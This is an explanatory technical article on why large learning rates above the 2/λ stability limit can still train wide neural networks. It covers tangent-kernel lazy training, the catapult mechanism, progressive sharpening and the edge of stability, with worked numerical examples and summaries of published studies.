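# Why large learning rates can improve test loss in wide neural networks beyond the stability limit

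## The stability limit and what it means for a wide network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. The training loss measures how badly the outputs miss on those examples. Gradient descent reduces this loss step by step. Each step multiplies the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) by a number η, called the learning rate or step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples, because using the full set at every step takes too much computation. The sampling adds some noise to each step.

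Most work on this subject uses mean squared error or cross-entropy as the loss. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between output and target. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

The test loss is the same loss on examples kept out of training, and test accuracy is the share of those examples that the network classifies correctly. With two classes, a correct answer has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67 if the network gave it a probability of 0.51, and only 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, though both count the same for accuracy. A confident mistake, with a probability of 0.01 on the correct class, has a loss of 4.6. So a change that makes a network overconfident can raise its test loss without changing its accuracy. This matters because much of the evidence on large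 learning rates is reported as test accuracy, even where the question is about test loss.

Optimisation theory gives an upper limit for the learning rate η, and this limit should hold most strictly in very wide networks. Practitioners train above it anyway. This often works, and the network often does better on unseen data than one trained below the limit.

### The limit on a quadratic loss

Take a single weight θ and the loss L(θ) = ½λθ², a parabola with its minimum at zero. Here λ is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss: a large λ means a narrow, steep valley. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

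θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so a positive η must be below the stability limit, 2/λ.

With λ = 2, the limit is η = 1. Start at θ = 1. A learning rate of 0.5 makes the factor zero, so a single step reaches the minimum. At 0.9 the factor is −0.8, so the weight goes to −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51. It crosses the minimum at every step but still converges, and after ten steps it is about a tenth of its original distance away. At 1.1 the factor is −1.2, so the weight goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, moving farther from the minimum each time. After ten steps it is 6.2 away and the loss is 38 times its starting value.

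A network has thousands or millions of weights, so its curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, which holds all the second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and each step multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the matching eigenvalue. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with a two-dimensional bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The limit on η is 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09, the factors are −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the shallow one, so both errors shrink. At η = 0.11, the shallow error shrinks slightly faster, with a factor of 0.89, but the steep factor is −1.2, so the run diverges. The largest eigenvalue therefore sets the limit for every direction. From here on, λ means that largest eigenvalue,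 also known as the sharpness.

The 2/λ limit applies to plain gradient descent on the full training set. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, changes this limit. For a momentum parameter β, Cohen and colleagues prove that Polyak's version diverges on a quadratic above (2 + 2β)/λ, which is 3.8/λ at the common setting β = 0.9. Nesterov's version diverges above about 1.36/λ at the same setting. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) expect mini-batch noise to shift the boundaries towards smaller learning rates once it dominates training.

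### The tangent kernel and lazy training

The loss of a real network is not quadratic in the weights. A very wide network at a small learning rate comes close, though, and the neural tangent kernel shows why. Some notation first. There are m training examples, each an input x_α with a target y_α, and each hidden layer has n neurons, which is the width. The loss is mean squared error with a factor of 1/(2m):

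L = (1/2m) Σ_α (f(x_α) − y_α)².

The tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced, takes two inputs and returns the inner product of the output's weight-gradients at those inputs. In the normalisation of Lewkowycz and colleagues it is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_μ),

where μ runs over all the weights. Roughly, it measures how far a step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x. Write e for the list of the m training errors f(x_α) − y_α. To first order, one step of gradient descent turns e into

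(I − ηΘ)e,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the parabola again, in m dimensions. Along each eigenvector of Θ the error gets multiplied by 1 − η times the eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue decides whether the whole thing is stable. Its value at initialisation, with the random weights in place before the first step, is λ₀.

We use λ for the largest eigenvalue of both the Hessian and the kernel Θ because the two are usually close in wide networks. The Hessian of this loss is the sum of two matrices. One has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Θ and usually dominates at the top of the spectrum when the network is wide. The other combines the training errors with the second derivatives of f.

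For most networks, the update rule above is accurate for only about one step, because Θ depends on the weights and changes as they do. Wide networks avoid this problem. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, show why for a network with one hidden layer whose output is a sum over n neurons, each scaled by 1/√n. The gradient for any one output weight is of order 1/√n, so that weight hardly moves. But the output adds up n of these small changes, each multiplied by another factor of 1/√n, and n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1, so the output still changes by an amount of order 1. The kernel Θ is an average over the neurons, so it barely changes either.

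Jacot and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network's kernel stays constant throughout training when the steps are infinitesimally small. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to steps of finite size. For large width n, the network's outputs stay within a distance of order 1/√n of those of a linear model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its initial weights. This model is linear in the weights but can be nonlinear in the input. The proof requires η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. This bound is just under 2/λ_max when λ_min is tiny. In one experiment at a practical width, a Wide ResNet (a convolutional image classifier) with 1,024 channels per layer was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.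 Its training and accuracy curves closely followed those of its linear counterpart.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour lazy training and argued that width alone does not cause it. Almost any smooth model whose output starts near zero will train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large constant, because a tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the data. Conversely, a two-layer network whose output is scaled by 1/n instead of 1/√n need not become lazy at any width. The claim that wide networks train like linear models therefore assumes a particular, though common, scaling. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks for images performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, an early hint that something useful happens outside it.

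Under that scaling and with mean squared error, the stability limit applies exactly to the infinitely wide network. The kernel cannot change, so at learning rates above 2/λ₀ the error along the top eigenvector grows at every step and training diverges.

### Four limits that papers confuse

Bahri and colleagues use "maximum learning rate" for the point where the linear description fails. Lewkowycz and colleagues call that point the "critical learning rate" and use "maximum" for a larger learning rate at which the real network fails. Similar confusions are easy to make elsewhere, so it helps to distinguish four quantities.

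| Limit | What happens above it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2/λ₀ | The linear model at initialisation diverges | From the largest eigenvalue before the first step |
| 2/λ at the current step | Gradient descent would diverge on the quadratic that matches the loss at the current weights | From the largest eigenvalue, recomputed during training |
| Maximum trainable rate | The real network diverges and does not train | By trial, or from a rule of thumb in λ₀ |
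| Convergence threshold | Training at a constant rate hovers at a positive loss | By trial at constant rates |

The two versions of 2/λ start out equal but can become very different during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, another convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, and the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The limit therefore fell from about 0.32 to about 0.0009. A learning rate of 0.01 is about thirty times below the limit at the start of that path and eleven times above it at the peak. An actual run at 0.01 would not reach that peak, because the sharpness stops rising near 2/η, in the regime known as the edge of stability. "Above the stability limit" can thus describe a run that begins there or one that reaches the limit later. The same study found that sharpness rises less during training as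 width grows, so this distinction is somewhat less pronounced in wide networks.

The maximum trainable rate is often several times 2/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues derived a maximum of 4/λ₀ for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity. In experiments, they found a maximum of about 12/λ₀ for networks with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, and closer to 4/λ₀ for networks with the smooth tanh function. The 12/λ₀ figure is empirical and has no proof. At learning rates between 2/λ₀ and the maximum, the loss first rises and the curvature then drops until training converges, which the paper calls the catapult effect. Multiples of 1/λ₀ are still far more informative than raw learning rates, because 2/λ₀ varies widely between networks. It was 6.25 for their fully connected network on handwritten digits, 0.18 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and around 0.0001 for a plain convolutional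 network, also on CIFAR-10. A learning rate of 0.1 is therefore well below 2/λ₀ for the first network but about a thousand times 2/λ₀ for the third.

Even so, the behaviour does not always change at 2/λ₀. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) write the learning rate as c/λ₀, with λ₀ taken from the Hessian, and identify several critical values of c. The resulting diagram depends on the network's depth and width.

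The convergence threshold comes from a different line of work. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports that above a certain constant rate, optimisation stays at some loss level and moves around a region without converging. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) define the threshold as the constant rate that separates this regime from ordinary convergence. They describe it as a small zone because it shifts with, for instance, the number of passes through the data. It has no simple formula in terms of λ₀. In the solvable network of Lewkowycz and colleagues, it would coincide with the maximum trainable rate, since every rate below 4/λ₀ converges to zero loss. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, which used mini-batches, a band of rates lies between the convergence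 threshold and the maximum trainable rate. The starting rates at the low end of that band gave the best test accuracy after a later switch to a small rate or after averaging the weights.

How the stability limit 2/λ₀ scales with the width n depends on the parametrisation, which is the rule for how initial weights and learning rates change with width.

Papers also use different constants, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Lee and colleagues sum the loss over the m examples without dividing by m, which makes λ larger and the permitted learning rate smaller by a factor of m, or 128 for their set of 128 digits. Bahri and colleagues leave the 1/m out of the kernel. Dropping the ½ from the squared error doubles the gradient, so the limit in terms of the kernel eigenvalue becomes 1/λ. The product of η and the top Hessian eigenvalue of the loss used in the experiment is safe to compare,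 because its critical value is 2 under all these conventions.

### Why success above the limit is a puzzle

If wide networks were linear models, changing the learning rate η could not improve their final test loss. In the closed-form solution that Lee and colleagues give for the linear model, the fully trained model depends on the kernel, the targets and the initial outputs, but not on η. Any learning rate below 2/λ₀ therefore leads to the same test loss from the same start, and η affects only how fast the model trains. Training diverges above 2/λ₀, so there is no trained model to test. Lewkowycz and colleagues add that all minima of the linear model have the same curvature under mean squared error, so a larger step could not lead to a flatter minimum either.

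At low learning rates, real networks behave much like this. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with ten different optimisers, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. They plotted loss and sharpness against physical time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, corrected for each optimiser's overall gain. The curves for the low-rate runs nearly coincided, while those for the high-rate runs differed from one another.

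Above the limit, networks that should diverge under the linear model instead train to a low loss, and many of them then do better on unseen data. In the experiments of Lewkowycz and colleagues, the best test accuracy for a fixed number of steps always came from a learning rate between 2/λ₀ and the maximum trainable rate. That comparison favours large learning rates, because training at a small rate progresses less in the same number of steps. At equal physical time (learning rate multiplied by number of steps), rates above 2/λ₀ matched or beat those below. These results are for test accuracy, which can improve without a fall in test loss.

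The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) presents "as large as possible but stable" as a reasonable heuristic for practitioners choosing a learning rate. The explanation has lagged behind the practice, and *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) still lists why large networks generalise at all among the field's central open problems. It looks for part of the answer in this regime.

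Large steps do harm on some tasks. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) tested recurrent models, which process a sequence one element at a time, on sequences longer than those in training. Runs at η = 0.016 and 0.017 stayed short of the edge of stability and came close to the Kalman predictor, a standard reference for such problems. Every run that reached the edge failed beyond the training length, although its minimum was relatively flat.

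## How training survives a step size above the limit

A linear model diverges at step sizes above 2/λ₀ because its curvature never changes, but in a real network the curvature can fall while the loss is rising. Lewkowycz and colleagues showed how this works in a network so small that two equations describe its training exactly.

### An exactly solvable network

The network has one hidden layer of n neurons, no non-linear activation, and a single training example with input 1 and target 0. The vector u holds the n weights from the input to the hidden layer, and v holds the n weights from the hidden layer to the output. The output is f = u·v/√n and the loss is f²/2. The task is trivial, since setting all the weights to zero solves it. But the output multiplies one set of weights by the other, so it is not linear in the weights, and that alone is enough for a catapult.

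With one example, the tangent kernel is a single number, which is also its largest eigenvalue:

λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n.

Curvature in this network is therefore the squared length of the weights divided by the width. If each weight is initially drawn from a standard normal distribution, λ₀ is close to 2 and f₀ is of order 1, regardless of the width.

One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

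u′ = u − (ηf/√n)v and v′ = v − (ηf/√n)u.

Multiplying out u′·v′/√n, and writing √n·f for u·v, gives the new output:

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f.

Adding up |u′|² and |v′|² in the same way gives the new curvature:

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

Both equations are exact, and the dynamics they describe depend mostly on f²/n. This ratio is tiny at the start of training in a wide network, so the curvature barely changes and each step multiplies the output by roughly 1 − ηλ₀, as on the parabola.

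If η is below 2/λ₀, that multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the output shrinks to zero while the curvature changes by at most order 1/n. This is lazy training again, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it the lazy phase.

In the catapult phase, where η lies between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows instead, and its sign flips at every step. Eventually f² becomes comparable to n and the curvature starts to change. The factor ηλ − 4 is negative, so the curvature can only decrease. Once it drops below 2/η, the output shrinks and the loss goes to zero.

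The loss cannot run away before the curvature has fallen far enough, because λ is a sum of squares and so never becomes negative. Each step reduces the curvature by at least (η/n)(4 − ηλ₀)f², and the total reduction cannot exceed λ₀. The sum of f² over all steps is therefore finite, which forces f towards zero. The η²f²/n term in the output equation can also shrink f for a step or two while the curvature is still too high. But once f is small, that term becomes negligible and f grows again, so training cannot converge until λ is below 2/η.

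When the learning rate η exceeds 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 becomes positive. A growing output then raises the curvature, which makes the output grow faster, and training diverges. So 4/λ₀ is the maximum learning rate at which this network can train.

### A worked example

In a run with n = 1,000, f₀ = 1 and λ₀ = 2, the stability limit is 2/λ₀ = 1 and the maximum trainable rate is 2. A learning rate of η = 1.5 therefore puts training in the middle of the catapult phase. The run can converge only once its curvature falls below 2/η ≈ 1.33.

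| Step | Output f | Loss f²/2 | Curvature λ | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 7.89 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| 3 | −7.76 | 30.1 | 1.97 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99.4 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 184.9 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 8.59 | 36.9 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 3.76 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
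| 20 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

For three steps, training appears to diverge, with the loss roughly quadrupling each time and the curvature hardly changing. Most of the fall in curvature then happens in two steps, while the loss is near its peak of about 185. The curvature had to fall below 1.33, but it ends near 0.12 because it keeps falling as long as the output is large. The same network trained at η = 0.9 would end with a curvature of 1.99.

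### How long the excursion takes

The output must grow from order 1 to order √n before the curvature changes appreciably. Each step multiplies the output by about ηλ₀ − 1, so this growth takes roughly log √n / log(ηλ₀ − 1) steps. In the example, the multiplier is 2 and √1,000 is about 32, or 2⁵, which matches the peak at step 5. A network a thousand times wider would take only about five more steps, though its loss would peak about a thousand times higher. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that in practical networks the whole process finishes within roughly the first hundred steps.

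The climb takes longer when the step size is only slightly above the limit. At ηλ₀ = 2.1 the multiplier is only 1.1, and reaching √1,000 takes about 36 steps. The time grows like 1/(ηλ₀ − 2), which runs of the same network at width 16,000 confirmed.

The logarithm also explains why an infinitely wide network diverges at step sizes above 2/λ₀, while every finite network of this kind converges up to 4/λ₀, however wide it is. The result depends on the order of the limits. If the number of steps is fixed as the width goes to infinity, training never reaches the turn, and only the growth remains. If the number of steps instead increases in proportion to log n, the catapult still occurs in the limit. Standard kernel theory takes the width to infinity first, so it has no catapult. Adding corrections in powers of 1/n does not recover it, because all the terms of such a series are of similar size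 at the peak.

### Why there is somewhere flatter to go

The smallest version of the mechanism has two weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which is zero along a curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is large where one weight is much bigger than the other and reaches its minimum of 2 where both equal 1. A run that starts where the curvature is high overshoots the valley floor and bounces between the walls. At η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the run then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the stability limit of 2/η ≈ 2.11.

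So a catapult is possible only if the solutions have different curvatures, which is not the case for a linear model under squared error. In the two-weight example, every solution has a curvature of at least 2, so training at a constant learning rate above 1 cannot converge to a solution. In the solvable network with a target y in place of 0, the minimum curvature among solutions is 2|y|/√n. This is about 0.06 for y = 1 and a width of 1,000, so the curvature can fall much further in a wide network.

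Training behaves nearly the same way with many examples. Lewkowycz and colleagues show that above the limit, the error grows fastest along the top eigenvector of the kernel. After a few steps, the vector of errors points almost entirely in that direction. From then on, the error along that eigenvector and the largest eigenvalue approximately obey the same pair of equations, with the same thresholds at 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀.

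### How far the model carries over

These results are not guaranteed to hold for deep nonlinear networks, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested them as predictions on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, all trained with mean squared error. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, λ stayed constant at learning rates below 2/λ₀. At rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, λ fell below 2/η, and the loss rose and came back down within ten steps. The Wide ResNet followed this pattern less closely, since its curvature rose before it fell.

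The predicted upper boundary fails for ReLU networks, which kept training at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀. Apart from the choice of non-linearity, the architecture made little difference, so this figure is a useful rule of thumb for ReLU networks, at least with squared error and no momentum. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU units have a separate way of lowering the curvature. In a small ReLU network trained on only one example, rates above 12/λ₀ made the neurons die, meaning that their output was stuck at zero, so the network returned zero instead of diverging.

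Proofs have since covered more networks. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, followed the squared length of all the weights, W = |u|² + |v|². For two-layer networks whose units have one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, on the same toy example as before, a step changes W to

W′ = W + ηf²(ηλ − 4).

The curvature λ in such a network is at most a²W/n, where a is the larger of the two slopes. If ηa²W/n is below 4 at the start, then ηλ is too, and the first step makes W smaller. The same condition therefore holds at the next step, and W keeps shrinking throughout the run. The loss can diverge only if the weights do, so it does not diverge. For a purely linear network, this argument gives the same 4/λ₀ bound as Lewkowycz and colleagues. Meltzer and Liu apply the same idea to quadratic models, whose output is at most quadratic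 in the weights, and extend the results to more general data. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their simulations catapults also occurred outside the proven range.

With ReLU, about half the units are off for any given input, so λ is only about half of W/n and this argument's proven range shrinks to nothing. Meltzer and Liu found another argument that works up to 4/λ₀. Beyond that they have only experiments, which suggest a different mechanism. Below about 4/λ₀ the weights shrink during training, whereas above it some updates enlarge them and they can end up larger than they began. Fewer units are active as the learning rate rises.

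| Network | Catapults up to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear | 4/λ₀ | Exact solution, Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Two-layer with two non-zero slopes | 4n/(a²W₀) | Proof, Meltzer and Liu |
| Two-layer ReLU, one example | 4/λ₀ | Proof, Meltzer and Liu |
| Deep tanh | about 4/λ₀ | Experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Deep ReLU | about 12/λ₀ | Experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues |

The unproven part of the ReLU range matters, because Lewkowycz and colleagues found their best test accuracies near its upper end.

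After the catapult, a wide network behaves like a linear model again, but with a different kernel. Lazy training resumes from a point it could not have reached on its own. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on 512 handwritten digits by replacing the network with its linear approximation, either at the start or after ten steps. The approximation made at step 10 matched the full network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀.

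Loss spikes are common when companies train large language models. Whether those spikes are catapults is an open problem, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

### Where in the network the spike happens

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Catapults in SGD* that a network keeps most of what it has learned when its loss rises several hundredfold and falls back within a few steps. They split the training errors into the part along the top five eigenvectors of the tangent kernel and the remainder, and tracked the loss from each. In one experiment, they trained a five-layer fully connected network on 128 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 6, above the stability limit of 3.6. The spike came from the loss along the top five eigenvectors, while the loss in all other directions kept falling almost without interruption.

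A direction is unstable only if its own eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. At a learning rate of 6 with a limit of 3.6, that eigenvalue must be more than 60% of the largest one, and few directions meet this condition. Raising η makes more directions unstable, but above the maximum trainable rate the whole run diverges, so the number stays small. Across all their experiments, which included a convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, Zhu and colleagues never needed more than ten eigenvectors to capture the spike. Once the curvature has dropped, only those few components have to shrink again, so the loss quickly returns to its old level.

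A catapult lowers λ, the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which raises the stability limit 2/λ, so a learning rate that was previously too high becomes stable. Zhu and colleagues used this to trigger repeated catapults. After the first spike in the loss had subsided, they raised the learning rate above the new limit, which caused a second spike and lowered λ further. They then repeated the procedure and reached a learning rate that makes the same network diverge if used from the start of training.

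The maximum trainable rate therefore depends on the starting point as much as on the network. A multiple such as 12/λ₀ limits the learning rate at the first step, but a run can exceed that limit by raising the rate in stages, which also lets the curvature fall further. All these runs used the full training set at every step, so none of the spikes came from sampling noise. With mini-batches, spikes also occur without an increase in the learning rate.

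### Curvature that rises to the limit

In the solvable network, the curvature λ never increases as long as ηλ is below 4. In real networks trained at ordinary rates, gradient descent tends to keep increasing the curvature while it is below 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. Their main example is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 2/600, a rate low enough for the run to stay stable throughout, the curvature dipped briefly and then rose until the network reached 99% training accuracy.

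At η = 0.01 the curvature can rise only to 200 before the run becomes unstable. When the curvature reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, a little further each time, as on the parabola. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then began falling again, though no longer smoothly, while the curvature hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training, which is behaviour known as the edge of stability. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales the activations inside the network) and in a small Transformer trained on text.

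A test shows that the learning rate holds the curvature down. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the curvature had levelled off at 200, and at step 6,000 cut the rate to 2/300. The curvature started to rise at once and levelled off again at about 300.

Many of their networks, though not all, followed the same path at every learning rate until they reached the edge. Plotted against physical time, the curvature curves coincided until each left the common path at its own 2/η. For such networks, the initial curvature, λ₀, and the highest curvature along the common path, λ_max, can be used to predict when a run will become unstable. At a learning rate below 2/λ_max, the run never becomes unstable. Between 2/λ_max and 2/λ₀, it starts out stable and reaches the edge later. Above 2/λ₀, it is unstable from the first step and begins with a catapult if it trains at all.

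It is much less clear why the curvature rises. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), theorists have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves progressive sharpening in one very small non-linear case with a logistic loss. In that case, the outputs on some examples move towards the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most, and the curvature rises at every step until it passes 2/η. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports stronger sharpening with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. It leaves out width because the evidence was too inconsistent.

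Sharpening does not always occur either. Lee and Lee found that at low learning rates the curvature of their networks fell and did not recover within 200,000 steps, and that it exceeded its initial value only at higher rates. Training time may partly explain this, since a run at a very low rate does not get far along the path in any feasible number of steps.

Until recently nearly all of this evidence came from small networks, because computing the top eigenvalue of the Hessian takes a great deal of compute in a large one. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead find the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss, and divide 2 by that rate. This takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. The result measures curvature along the update rather than along the direction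 of highest curvature, so it can be lower than λ, but in smaller models the two rose and fell together. Using this measure, they found progressive sharpening in the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In smaller language models, the curvature fell while the learning rate was increasing, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed at the end, much as in the experiment with the cut at step 6,000.

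### Why the curvature stays near 2/η

On a parabola, swings that start to grow never stop growing. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why they stop in a network. The explanation requires the cubic term of the Taylor expansion, which a parabola doesn't have.

A simple picture of the loss surface is a valley whose floor slopes gently downhill and whose walls get steeper further down. Moving down the floor lowers the loss and raises the curvature λ across the valley. This rise in curvature is progressive sharpening. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the top eigenvector, and let y be the amount by which λ exceeds 2/η. Near the floor, the loss is the height of the floor plus ½λx².

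Two constants describe the valley. The first, α = −∇L·∇λ, measures how fast the curvature λ rises as training moves down the valley floor. The second, β = |∇λ|², measures how strongly the curvature varies with position.

1. **The curvature rises.** While x is small, each step moves down the floor and increases y by ηα.
2. **The swings grow.** Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. Since λ = 2/η + y, this equals −(1 + ηy). Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows.
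3. **The swings push the curvature down.** High up on the wall, the term ½λx² matters. At a given distance from the floor, the loss is lower where the walls are less steep, so the gradient now has a component ½x²∇λ, and gradient descent moves against it, back towards the flatter part of the valley. The change in y per step becomes η(α − ½βx²), which is negative once |x| exceeds √(2α/β).
4. **The swings die down.** When y has become negative, the multiplier is smaller than 1 in size, x shrinks, and the curvature starts to rise again.

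Together this gives a pair of equations:

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x and y′ = y + η(α − ½βx²).

The equations have the form of a predator–prey model. Curvature above 2/η makes the oscillations grow, and larger oscillations reduce the curvature. The only equilibrium is at y = 0 and |x| = √(2α/β), where the weights jump between the two walls of the valley with constant amplitude and the curvature is exactly 2/η. In the simplest version of the equations, the system circles this point forever, but in the experiments of Damian and colleagues it settled there after a few cycles.

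Meanwhile, training continues normally in the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of an algorithm that minimises the loss while keeping λ at or below 2/η. The loss of this constrained algorithm falls at every step. The swings add about x²/η to the loss of the real run, so it fluctuates from step to step but falls over the long run. The equations closely predicted the loss and curvature of two small image networks and a two-layer Transformer trained with squared error. Some runs with logistic loss needed a more general version of the equations.

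The paper acknowledges gaps in its argument. It assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it, and the proof covers only a limited stretch of training. The proof also assumes that only one eigenvalue is above the limit, but in practice the next few rise to 2/η too, and the motion then becomes visibly more erratic.

Self-stabilisation also offers a reason for learning-rate warmup, which starts with a small rate and increases it over the first part of training. If λ₀ is far above 2/η, the swings may diverge before the curvature falls, but if it is only slightly above, the curvature falls and the rate can increase a little more. The repeated catapults of Zhu and colleagues are a coarse version of the same procedure.

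### What the theory of 2026 adds

Damian and colleagues describe the motion around the edge but do not prove that training ends anywhere. Some of the newer work supplies such proofs for restricted problems. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, study squared error with any number of examples, close to the flattest of the perfect solutions. They find coordinates in which the motion separates. Along the set of solutions, gradient descent moves towards lower curvature, in steps proportional to the square of the swing. Across it, the swing in the top direction follows

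x′ = (1 − ηλ)x + x³

up to smaller terms, and all other errors die out.

The outcome of the run depends on λ*, the curvature of the flattest solution. If η is below 2/λ*, the run converges to a solution that is not quite the flattest. At exactly 2/λ*, it converges slowly to the flattest one. Slightly above 2/λ*, no solution is flat enough, and the run ends up alternating forever between two points. When ηλ* = 2 + ε, the equation maps x = √ε to −√ε and back, which gives the size of the jump. The loss then hovers at a small positive value, as it does above the convergence threshold. Here that threshold is 2/λ*, but the formula holds only near such solutions and without mini-batch noise. The theorem applies to deep matrix factorisation, which amounts to training a deep linear network, and does not cover several unstable directions at once.

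In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) goes beyond squared error to a loss l that depends on the product of two weights, and studies runs that start with a curvature slightly above 2/η. The condition for convergence is that 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ is positive at the minimum of l, which Gan calls product-stability. Binary cross-entropy meets this condition as long as its minimum lies at a finite output. In a run that converges, the output first settles into jumping between two values while the curvature hardly changes. The curvature then drifts down to just below 2/η, and the jumps shrink to zero. The final curvature is below 2/η by an amount proportional to η, and Gan gives the constant.

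The third and fourth derivatives of squared error are zero, so the expression is zero and the theorem does not apply. The worked example above is consistent with this. With squared error and a target of 0, nothing limited the output's growth until the curvature had collapsed, and the run ended at a curvature of 0.12, far below 2/η.

Other papers describe the edge itself. *Edge Flow* (2026) replaces the discrete steps with a continuous-time model that still contains η, and reproduces both the loss spikes and the oscillating curvature. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold from a quantity defined for a single step. It finds that in two-layer linear networks of any width, the two-point jump appears gradually as η passes the threshold. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends self-stabilisation to mini-batches, where the noise adds to the swings and the curvature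 levels off below 2/η.

### How the edge differs from a catapult at the start

Cohen and colleagues suggest seeing the edge of stability as a "never-ending series of micro-catapults". The edge of stability and a catapult have related mechanisms, since in both, growing oscillations across a valley move the weights to where the valley is flatter. But they start differently and leave the weights in different places.

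A catapult starts with a learning rate set above 2/λ₀. The run can be far over the limit from the first step, so the swing grows quickly. In the worked example, with ηλ = 3, the output doubled in size at every step. At the edge of stability, training itself raises the curvature to the limit, and the run is never far over it. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 202, just above the limit of 200, each step enlarges the swing by 2%, so it takes 35 steps to double.

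After a catapult, the curvature may lie well below 2/η, and in a very wide network it stays there. At the edge of stability, the curvature stays near 2/η for as long as progressive sharpening keeps pushing it up. Progressive sharpening weakens with width, at least under the usual kernel scaling, but the catapult occurs at any finite width. A very wide network trained above 2/λ₀ may therefore go through one catapult and never reach the edge. In a network of ordinary width, the catapult can take the curvature below 2/η, and progressive sharpening can then bring it back. For such a network, the lasting effect of a large learning rate is to cap the curvature, and the early loss spike matters less than it would in a very wide one.

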